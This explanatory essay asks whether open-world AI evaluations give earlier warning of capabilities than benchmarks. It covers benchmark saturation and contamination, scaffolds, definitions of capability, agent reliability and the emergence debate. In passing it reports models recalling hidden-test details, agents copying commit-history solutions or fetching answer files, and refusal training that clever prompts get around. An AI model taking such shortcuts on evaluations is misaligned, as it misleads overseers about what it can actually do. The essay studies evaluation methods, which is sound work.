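# Do real-world, open-ended evaluations reveal AI capabilities before standard benchmarks do?

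## Benchmarks, saturation and real-world tests

Researchers measure what AI systems can do mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of precisely specified tasks. A program usually does the scoring, and the result is one number, most often the percentage of tasks solved. Because every model is given the same tasks, anyone can compare models with each other and over time. Developers put the scores in launch announcements, companies look at them when choosing what to buy, and policy analysts cite them as evidence of how fast AI is advancing.

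Since early 2025, some researchers have also tested AI systems by giving them one long job in a realistic setting, such as running a small shop, and then closely reading the record of what they did. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call such tests open-world evaluations and argue that they can give early warning of what AI will soon be able to do. Checking this claim about timing requires defining what counts as a benchmark, what counts as an open-world evaluation, and what the warning is supposed to come before.

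### How benchmarks wear out

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes each task from a bug report or change request that a human programmer has already dealt with in one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change to the code. The changed code is then run against tests that failed before the human fix and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. The model can't see any of these tests, and it gets credit for a problem only if all of them pass.

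Some of those tests were faulty, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which it published in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers came to report scores on it routinely when they launched models. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them or shows the limits of their ability, which can happen well below 100%. OpenAI had at least six engineers look at each of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems. Some tests, for instance, passed only if the new code used a particular function name that the problem never mentioned. If none of those 82 problems is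 fairly solvable, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84% on the full set of 500.

Models had seen some of the answers, though. Contamination, the leaking of test problems or solutions into training data, is hard to avoid when the problems come from public code. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix, or specific wording from the problem, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem did not ask for, and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites 2024 work that found the same trouble with two coding benchmarks older than SWE-bench Verified, with a gap of 32 to 62.5% between models' performance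 on the problems most like their training data and on those least like it.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Ganhotra reports that the best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI withdrew its endorsement when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories (the logs of past changes to the code), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent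 of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Harder coding tests exist. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had practising engineers write 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects, chose the final set to be difficult for current models, and kept 76 of the tasks private to limit contamination. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the seven models tested, with 67.3% in November 2026.

The ARC-AGI series has been through the same cycle faster. Its abstract puzzles, devised by the researcher François Chollet, test whether a system can work out a rule it has not met before. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that models took four years to get from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1. At the end of 2024, o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. The winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal,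 2026). ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, places the system in small games without telling it the rules or the goal. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% in the more favourable of two set-ups, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In December, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported a score of 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card.

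A benchmark can fail to register progress at either end of its scale. It saturates at the top, and at the bottom it has a floor, a range in which scores stay at or near zero even though ability may be growing. ARC-AGI-3 went from its floor to its ceiling in about six months, so its scores were a useful measure of progress for a fairly short time.

Benchmarks are now routinely replaced. Kapoor and colleagues list tau-bench, where a system must help a simulated customer, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, among the popular benchmarks that got successors within two years. Tau-bench is already on its third version.

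### Agents, scaffolds and what a score measures

Most of these newer benchmarks test agents, which are AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called a scaffold (or harness). A score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, and the scaffold can make a very large difference.

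The 99.9% above, for example, came from one of two scaffolds in which ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra. In the standard scaffold, which is the same for every developer's model, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and its best score was 62.7%. The scaffold that produced the 99.9% keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The difference was larger at low reasoning effort, where the model scored 17.5% in the standard scaffold and 98.0% in the other.

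Over the summer, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, although the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the shortfall to the official scaffold. When OpenAI let the model retain its reasoning and condensed its history, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts the improved score at 38.3%, though OpenAI got it outside the official test environment.

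By contrast, CAIS runs every model in the same bare scaffold to make the comparison fair. This is reasonable for ranking models, but it can hide what a model could do when set up well. Someone who looked only at the standard ARC-AGI-3 score would have considerably underrated GPT-6 Astra.

All this bears on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability people take it to measure. SWE-bench can overstate a model's skill at software engineering. Kapoor and colleagues cite work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showing that project maintainers would reject many of the solutions that pass its tests. Benchmarks can also understate ability. An agent may fail a web task because of a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out, even if it could have done everything else. ARC Prize acknowledges that its own test, whose games have fixed rules and definite goals,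 "does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world."

### What makes an evaluation open-world

Open-world evaluations predate the term. In February 2025, Anthropic had a Claude model play the game Pokémon Red and streamed the results. That June, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which a Claude agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's office with real customers and real money. The term "open-world evaluation" came in the spring of 2026, when Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues published an essay, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, followed in May by a paper of the same title. They place these tests at the far end of a five-level gradient. Evaluators have moved toward that end as simpler tests saturated.

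| Level | Examples | What evaluators look at | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn questions | MMLU, GPQA | Whether the answer is right, often multiple choice | People rarely use AI this way, and leading models have largely saturated these tests |
| Open-ended chat | WildBench, Arena-Hard-Auto | The quality of a free-form reply | Short exchanges only |
| Outcome-only agent benchmarks | SWE-bench, WebArena | Whether the agent finished the task | No information on how it did so |
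| Agent benchmarks with log analysis | METR's Time Horizon | The outcome and the record of the agent's steps | Predefined tasks in a sandbox |
| Open-world evaluations | Project Vend | Mainly a close reading of what the agent did | Hard to repeat, and no use for ranking models |

(A sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment in which an agent can do no outside harm and meets no outside surprises.)

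Kapoor and colleagues use five dimensions to decide whether an evaluation belongs at the last level. The first is openness, or whether the agent works among live users, services or platforms. The second is length, or whether the job would take a person days or weeks and has many interdependent steps. The third is the number of tasks, which should be one or a few because nobody can read hundreds of long runs closely. The fourth is human intervention, or whether people may step in during the run to clear an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. The fifth is the method of judgment, which should rest mainly on the agent's logs and not on an average score. No single dimension is decisive, so they are considered together.

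This definition is loose, as the paper acknowledges, and some of its own examples fit it poorly. In five of the ten open-world evaluations the paper surveys, humans did nothing beyond setup, which the human-intervention dimension is meant to exclude. In practice, an evaluation seems to qualify if it has very few tasks, each of them long, and someone reads the logs.

### Cases on the border

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns code in the language C into instructions a machine can run. The agents worked in a sandbox, so the project doesn't meet the criterion of openness. Kapoor and colleagues count it as an "open-world" evaluation anyway, because it was a single two-week job that people monitored and then judged by its qualities and defects. That seems right, but it means an "open-world" evaluation can take place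 entirely in a sandbox. This one tested long stretches of coding, but not how the agents cope with strangers or other people's websites.

Anthropic used agents to look for security holes in Firefox. This was a real-world setting, but the purpose was to get the holes fixed, and measuring the agents was at most a by-product. Kapoor and colleagues would count such work only if someone had documented the agent's role systematically and in public. That condition is not among the five dimensions, and it concerns the write-up more than the work. It can also introduce bias, because people write up the deployments that astonish them and forget the ones where the agent failed. A list of early warnings drawn from documented deployments will therefore tend to make the method look better than it is.

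GDPval is OpenAI's collection of tasks modelled on paid professional work. In OpenAI's version, human experts grade the results, which brings it close to an open-world evaluation, although Kapoor and colleagues point out in the essay that the graders look at the finished product and not at the logs. Most people meet GDPval through GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis in which a language model does the grading. The tasks are the same, but this change makes it an outcome-only agent benchmark, two levels down. The category therefore depends on how a task is run and judged, so anyone who wants to know which kind of test gave a signal first has to date the individual run rather than rely on the test's name.

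### Earlier than what?

The case for early warning comes mainly from the same group. Along with the term, they launched CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), in which 17 researchers from universities, government, industry and non-profits plan to run a new open-world evaluation every month or two. Several had run such tests before, and their views on where AI is going vary. In the first CRUX experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with very little help. The group took this as a warning that app stores should prepare for automated spam.

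Whether tests like this one reveal capabilities before benchmarks do depends on which benchmarks they are compared with. For saturated benchmarks, the claim is close to trivially true. SWE-bench Verified can barely measure further gains in coding ability, so almost any test that still can will show them first. A comparison with the hardest benchmarks available at the time is more informative, but that set changes quickly. In May 2026, Kapoor and colleagues still listed SWE-Bench Pro as unsaturated, but by July OpenAI had withdrawn its support for it.

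"Before" is also ambiguous. It may mean before benchmark scores show the same capability, or before the capability is in wide use. The interval in either case is the lead time, but the two claims need different evidence. Showing that an open-world evaluation revealed a capability before benchmarks did requires a date for each. Showing that it preceded wide use requires only the evaluation and a later record of adoption, and a benchmark might have given as much notice. The paper's abstract makes the weaker claim, that these evaluations can give "early warning of capabilities that may soon become widespread." A later passage makes the comparison with benchmarks, calling benchmark performance "poorly suited to such early warning". The App Store result alone supports the claim about wide use much better than the comparison with benchmarks.

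Benchmarks are still useful, and Kapoor and colleagues call open-world evaluation a complement to them. A handful of open-world runs cannot rank models, because the same agent may vary more from one run to the next than two agents differ from each other. For ranking, they would keep benchmarks, including saturated ones, which can still show how cheaply and consistently a model works. They also suggest using open-world evaluations to find tasks that agents cannot yet do, then building new benchmarks from those tasks. If that catches on, open-world tests will often come first because the benchmarks will not exist yet.

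## When an AI system can be said to have a capability

Which kind of test revealed a capability first depends on what counts as having that capability. "The agent can publish an iPhone app" might mean that it has done so once, can do so with help, does so reliably, or does so at a price someone would pay. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

The first CRUX experiment supports them to very different degrees. The app is in Apple's store, so the agent has done the job once. People intervened five times, but Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of the interventions to Apple's rules or a software crash and only one, a lapse over login details, to the agent. The agent made only one full attempt, so its reliability is unknown. The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking, over ten days,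 whether Apple had reached a decision. Partway through, the agent switched without prompting to a cheaper way of checking, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3, so a second app would probably have cost much less.

Systems with similar accuracy can also differ widely in price. On Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, two models from early 2025 both scored 56%, but running the benchmark cost $11.36 for one and $42.11 for the other. A third model scored 54% and cost $180.49.

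The four claims don't form a sequence in which each implies the ones before it. A system can be cheap but unreliable, or reliable only with a person's help.

### Harding and Sharadin's account

Philosophers have argued since the early 20th century about what it means for a person to be able to do something. Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply that debate to AI models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They want an account of capability that meets three conditions, which they illustrate with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

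The first condition is reliability. Kevin could be right about a single vase by luck, so he has to succeed across a range of them. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random. It has a tiny chance of printing a correct proof of any given theorem, but nobody would say it can prove theorems.

An account of capability should also separate competence from performance. Kevin may fail to judge porcelain correctly in a dark room, but he still has the ability. Similarly, a model may do much better with a different prompt even though its weights haven't changed.

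Finally, success must not be a coincidence. If Kevin has memorised the labels of these vases, a perfect score shows only that he recognises them. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without doing the addition. The contamination of SWE-bench Verified is the same problem on a larger scale.

Harding and Sharadin's definition tries to satisfy all of this. A model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions (the prompt, the sampling settings, the scaffold), it reliably succeeds when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. Loosely, the model would reliably succeed if it tried. "Tried" here doesn't imply that the model has intentions, and Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for it. If the task is addition, an evaluator changes something relevant, such as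 23 to 24, and checks that the answer changes, then changes something irrelevant, such as "+" to "plus", and checks that the answer stays the same. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail this test and measures how often the model succeeds on the rest. If very few outputs are left, the evidence is weak.

The test is hard to apply to some tasks, such as translation, where Harding and Sharadin concede that any change to the input may be relevant. It is also hard to apply to long jobs, because rerunning a two-week compiler project with dozens of slightly altered instructions is impractical. In an open-world evaluation, evaluators instead have to read the logs to see how the agent arrived at its result.

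A well-known objection to accounts of this kind is that an agent might be unable to try something it would succeed at if it tried. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to write hate speech. Most people would say that the model had lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and suggest a further condition, that some action leading to success must be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a real probability of producing it. This condition correctly implies that the imagined model lacks the ability. Actual refusal training is far from perfect, since clever prompts get around it and a little further training can undo it, so evaluators have good reason to think that a model that refuses a task may well be able to do it.

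Harding and Sharadin deliberately leave benchmarks out of their definition of a capability. Most capabilities have no benchmark, and they think some, such as making new scientific discoveries, may never have a good one because nobody can specify success in advance. If they are right, a model can have a capability that no benchmark can yet detect, and the case for open-world evaluation depends on this being possible.

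They do not say how reliably a model must succeed to count as having a capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on a model's probability of solving a problem. Success is practically impossible below the first, which is near zero. Above the second, the model has a stable ability and is not just making "lucky guesses". *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items, so one failed item does not show that a model lacks it. No single threshold would suit every purpose. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, usually uses a 50% success rate, which would be far too low for issuing refunds. For some harmful capabilities, Harding and Sharadin note, a single success may be enough to cause concern. A lower threshold also makes a capability seem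 to emerge earlier.

### One success, or many in a row

Some simple arithmetic shows how far "it did it once" can be from "it does it reliably". Let *p* be the probability that a system succeeds at a given task on one attempt, and suppose that the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the probability that all *k* succeed is p^k. With *p* = 0.02 and *k* = 50, pass@k is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With *p* = 0.7, the probability of eight successes in a row is 0.7^8, or about 6%.

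| Success rate per attempt | At least one of 8 | All 8 | At least one of 50 | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | almost 0 | 64% | almost 0 |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 6% | almost 100% | almost 0 |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% | almost 100% | 61% |

A system that nearly always fails can still produce an impressive demonstration if someone runs it 50 times and shows the best result. Even a system that usually succeeds may be too unreliable to handle eight customers in a row. Whether one success in many attempts is enough, or the system must succeed every time, depends largely on whether anyone can easily recognise a success. A proof checker can pick the one good proof out of 50, but choosing the best attempt doesn't help once an agent has sent a refund to the wrong person.

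Even when checking is free, low reliability makes each success more expensive. The average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate *p*, so if a $10 attempt works 2% of the time, a success costs $500 on average. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators who can afford the extra runs report pass@k or the success rate per dollar alongside a best-case result.

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, so it doesn't show how reliably an agent solves each one. An agent that scores 70% may solve 70% of the tasks every time and the rest never, in which case its user can learn which tasks to give it. Or it may have a 70% chance of solving each task, and then the user can't rely on it for any of them.

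### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. They also used 26 customer-service tasks from Tau-bench, after leaving out 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors.

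Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions, and the team turned off random variation in the model's output where the model allowed it. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data the agents received. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was in its answer. From the results they calculated 12 metrics of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Predictability here means how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety means how often and how badly it breaks the rules of the job. The overall reliability score averages the first three and keeps safety separate, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

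Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months of releases, while reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on tau-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* currently lists the least accurate agent at 16.7% accuracy and 0.69 reliability, and the most accurate at 80.0% and 0.85. One generation of OpenAI models shows the same pattern. On tau-bench, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3% accuracy and 0.81 reliability, and its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 reports 79.5% and 0.89. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was no more reliable than its predecessor.

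Most agents coped well with broken tools. Rewording the instructions hurt many of them more, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different search. Recent models have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they have not become better at telling which of their answers are wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of attempting a task.

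The gap is probably real, but comparing the two scores directly exaggerates it. Reliability starts high, partly because nearly every agent does well on robustness, so it has less room to rise. From the least to the most accurate agent, accuracy rises by about three quarters of the distance to a perfect score, and reliability by about half. An agent can also score high on outcome consistency by failing consistently. The score for each task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04, but five failures also give 1. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 on this measure, higher than an agent more than four times as accurate.

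The team's first version, from February 2026, miscalculated the same measure by giving a zero to every task on which the five outcomes were not identical. The main finding still held after the correction. In *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on the first version, outcome consistency ranges from 30% to 75%. It now ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, though the team also added newer models and repaired the scaffold between versions.

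The essay considers whether very high accuracy would make reliability irrelevant. Its authors think an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, and they doubt that current agents are on course for that. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so they don't expect reliability to keep rising in a straight line, which they note would take it to 100% in about three years. The study does not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so it doesn't show how large the gap is now.

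### What a success shows and what a failure shows

A genuine success shows that a system can do a task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. Harding and Sharadin define a model as having a capability if *some* set of conditions brings it out, so an evaluator can show that a model has a capability by finding one such set. To show that the model lacks it, the evaluator would have to rule out every prompt, tool and budget that might have worked. How informative a failure is therefore depends on elicitation, the effort researchers put into getting a model's best performance.

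Many failures have nothing to do with the ability being tested. Besides CAPTCHAs, Kapoor and colleagues mention refusals and limits on how often an agent may use a service. When Princeton's team checked its own GAIA scaffold, it found that the agent had failed every task that came with an Excel spreadsheet because the scaffold lacked software needed to open the file. Anyone who saw only the scores could have concluded that the models were bad at spreadsheets.

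A system may also fail a task because of a limited budget or bad luck. Anthropic's C compiler cost about $20,000, too much to spend on each of several hundred benchmark tasks. A system with a 2% chance of success on each attempt will fail 50 times in a row about 36% of the time.

The more alternative explanations evaluators rule out, the stronger a failure is as evidence that an AI system lacks a capability. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents that had six days and thousands of dollars to answer research questions. Human experts rejected the papers both agents produced. Both agents finished with more than half of their API budget (the money for running models) unspent, so a small budget can't be the reason they failed, but the scaffold might be. A reader commented that deciding how to spend time and money may depend on the scaffold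 as much as on the model, and the researchers say they are working on testing possible scaffold improvements.

In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, asked for evaluations that set reliable upper bounds on what agents can do "within available budgets." The qualification matters because an upper bound that evaluators find with one budget and one set of techniques may not hold for someone with more money or a better scaffold.

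Successes can also mislead, for example when the agent could look up the answer. The GAIA scaffold that broke the spreadsheet tasks also gave the agent access to a folder containing the correct answers. Its file paths included the benchmark's name, and in many cases the agent went straight to a website that hosted the answers. Princeton has since removed these ways of getting the answers. The problem is harder to fix in open-world evaluations because they often need the live internet. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, it can be hard to tell whether an agent is good at a kind of task or has looked up a solution to that particular one, and the amount it can look up grows every year.

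A person may also have done the hard part, particularly where the rules allow people to step in, or the grader may have been too lenient. Apple approved the CRUX app although its sound switch did nothing. The broken switch doesn't undermine the claim that the agent can get an app published, since approval was the goal, but it would undermine a claim that the agent can make good apps. A success therefore shows more than a failure only after someone has checked how the success came about and exactly what was achieved.

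### Rare successes, hints and new scaffolds

Suppose a system succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts. Blind guessing would open a lock with a three-digit code just as often, so that success rate would not show a capability. Random typing would practically never produce a working compiler, so one genuine success at writing one shows that the task is within the system's reach, though the system is still far from reliable. At that rate, 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 3,000 attempts have about a 95% chance. If a program can check the results, a system that makes 3,000 attempts and keeps one that works is fairly reliable, though expensive. Without the checker, the same model is close to useless, because someone has to search through the failures by hand.

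Hints are harder to classify. If a person tells a stuck agent to reread the last error message, it seems fair to credit the success to the system, because a scaffold could give that advice automatically. If the person supplies the idea that the task was meant to test, the success belongs to the person and the agent together. Harding and Sharadin treat what people can do with a model as a separate kind of claim, since inexperienced programmers might be able to write malware using a model even if the model could not write it alone. The claim about the programmers may well matter more to someone worried about malware, but it doesn't show that the model could do the job unaided. If a report leaves out the hint, readers can't tell whether the agent succeeded alone or with help.

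When an unchanged model gets different results with a new scaffold, it is unclear whether the capability belongs to the model alone or to the model and scaffold together. In December 2025, Princeton researchers declared CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, solved by Claude Opus 4.5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code. They had published their first results for the same model the week before, and then Nicholas Carlini told them about an updated scaffold, according to Princeton's *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter*. A smaller example comes from Snorkel AI's MBABench 2.0, which has 101 tasks in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets. OpenAI's Astra passed 15.8% of them in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 7.9% in ChatGPT. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 7.9% in Claude Code, so Astra's score is double Fable's in Codex and equal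 to it in ChatGPT.

Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core mathematical function and treat nearly everything around it as background conditions. On that view, Opus 4.5 already had the ability and the new scaffold only brought it out. But they also say that when a scaffold becomes complex enough, the whole is better regarded as a new model. They consider the boundary between model and scaffold largely a matter of convention, which seems right. A scaffold that only preserves a model's notes is easy to treat as background, but one that breaks a job into pieces, assigns them to a team of agents and tests the results is doing part of the work. One way to find out how much is to see whether a weaker model also succeeds in the same scaffold.

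When dating a capability, it is safer to attribute it to a system than to a model alone, because tests are always run on systems. The date then applies to a particular model with a particular scaffold, budget and amount of help. The model by itself still matters for anticipating future capabilities, since a better scaffold can appear within a week of the first disappointing score.

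## Why the date a capability emerges depends on the measure

The date a capability emerges depends on how evaluators score the attempts, as well as on the model, the scaffold and the budget. Researchers argued about this in 2022 and 2023 when they debated emergence, the appearance of a capability that earlier or smaller models did not show. Evaluators can't use benchmarks to anticipate capabilities that really do appear suddenly, but if the suddenness comes from the scoring, a benchmark with better scoring might have let them do so.

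### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. The paper collects dozens of examples. On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until their scores jumped at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

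A flat score can mislead researchers about why a model fails. GPT-3 stayed at chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and 540 billion parameters.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) explains how scoring can make a smooth improvement look sudden. If a model's chance *p* of getting a single token right rises smoothly with size, and a test gives credit only when all *L* tokens of an answer are right, the score is roughly p^L, assuming errors are independent. As models grow, this score stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply, and the rise comes later for longer answers. This fits the table from Wei and colleagues, in which GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers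 at 13 billion parameters but needed 175 billion for four and five digits.

To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by counting how many tokens one would have to change to make each answer right. Performance then improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two ways of scoring, one requiring an exact match and the other giving all or nothing for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in small networks that recognised handwritten characters. These networks improved gradually with size, but seemed to improve suddenly when they got credit only for getting several images right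 together.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains, and had found such gains in six BIG-Bench tasks, although they did not think this fully explained emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported cases of emergence were mirages.

### Twenty steps in a row

The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, all of which must go right, and an agent has a 90% chance of success at each step. It will finish the job 0.90^20 of the time, or about 12%.

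| Accuracy per step | Average steps right, out of 20 | Whole job right | Whole job right if a person may fix one failed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% | 7% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% | 39% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% | 74% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% | 98% |

If a job takes 20 independent steps and every step must succeed, raising an agent's success rate per step from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 11 percentage points to its success rate on the whole job, and going from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 70. Someone who looks only at finished jobs therefore sees almost no progress for a while and then a sudden jump, even though the agent has been improving steadily at the individual steps.

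A long task scored only by its outcome shows progress later than a test of its separate steps, which is a problem for the view that long real-world tasks give the earliest signal. An open-world evaluation can make up for this by letting a person clear an obstacle, which more than triples the success rate when the agent has a 0.90 chance of completing each step. Someone can also read the logs and see that the agent got 18 steps right.

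The steps in a real task are not independent. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than the figures in the table, but mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which early errors raised the error rate at later steps, though a model that reasoned at length before answering stayed fairly stable over 100 turns.

### Some jumps are real

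A common reply to the mirage argument is that people often care about the all-or-nothing result. A programmer wants code that runs, and she can't predict from a smoother score when she will get it.

Some jumps remained under smoother scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared their scores on 12 tests with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, two exams and two sets of mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, whatever their size. The probability that the models gave to the right answer on the two exams showed the same threshold.

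One smooth measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It penalises a model according to how far its probabilities are from the truth, and LaMDA's jumps had disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used it. Du and colleagues object that a better Brier score need not mean a model is more able to do the task. A model that guesses at random among four answers and gives its guess a probability of 1 gets an average penalty of 1.5. If it gives all four answers equal probability instead, the penalty falls to 0.75, even though it is no better at identifying the right answer.

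Schaeffer's later work also makes prediction look harder. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined how closely scores on individual questions followed the amount of computing used in training. On a science test, the raw probability of the right answer followed it closely for about 90% of questions. When they instead measured that probability as a share of the total given to the listed answers, the figure fell to 40%, because the result also depended on how much probability the model gave the wrong answers. Using the Brier score did not solve the problem.

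The date a capability first appears may also depend partly on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their data. When asked to add numbers longer than any in their training, models of the same size often fell into two groups, one that could do it and one that couldn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common result flipped from failure to success. The researchers saw the same split when they reset the last layers of a half-billion-parameter language model 80 times and retrained it partly on MMLU questions. The split remained when they used a continuous measure. A developer that trains its largest model only once gets a single draw from such a distribution, so whether that model shows the capability may be partly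 chance.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a mechanism for some of these jumps. They studied small models on simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then leapt within a short stretch of training, just as the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When they copied those attention patterns into a version of the model saved shortly before the leap, that version gained most of the ability. Predicting one token is much simpler than publishing an app, but in these cases the model itself changed abruptly.

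The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence and not others. That seems right, so models that score at a benchmark's floor may be getting steadily closer to succeeding, or they may have made no progress that anyone could measure.

### Looking below the floor

Two groups have tried to forecast a capability while scores are still near zero. If their methods work well, benchmarks could compete with open-world evaluations as a source of early warning.

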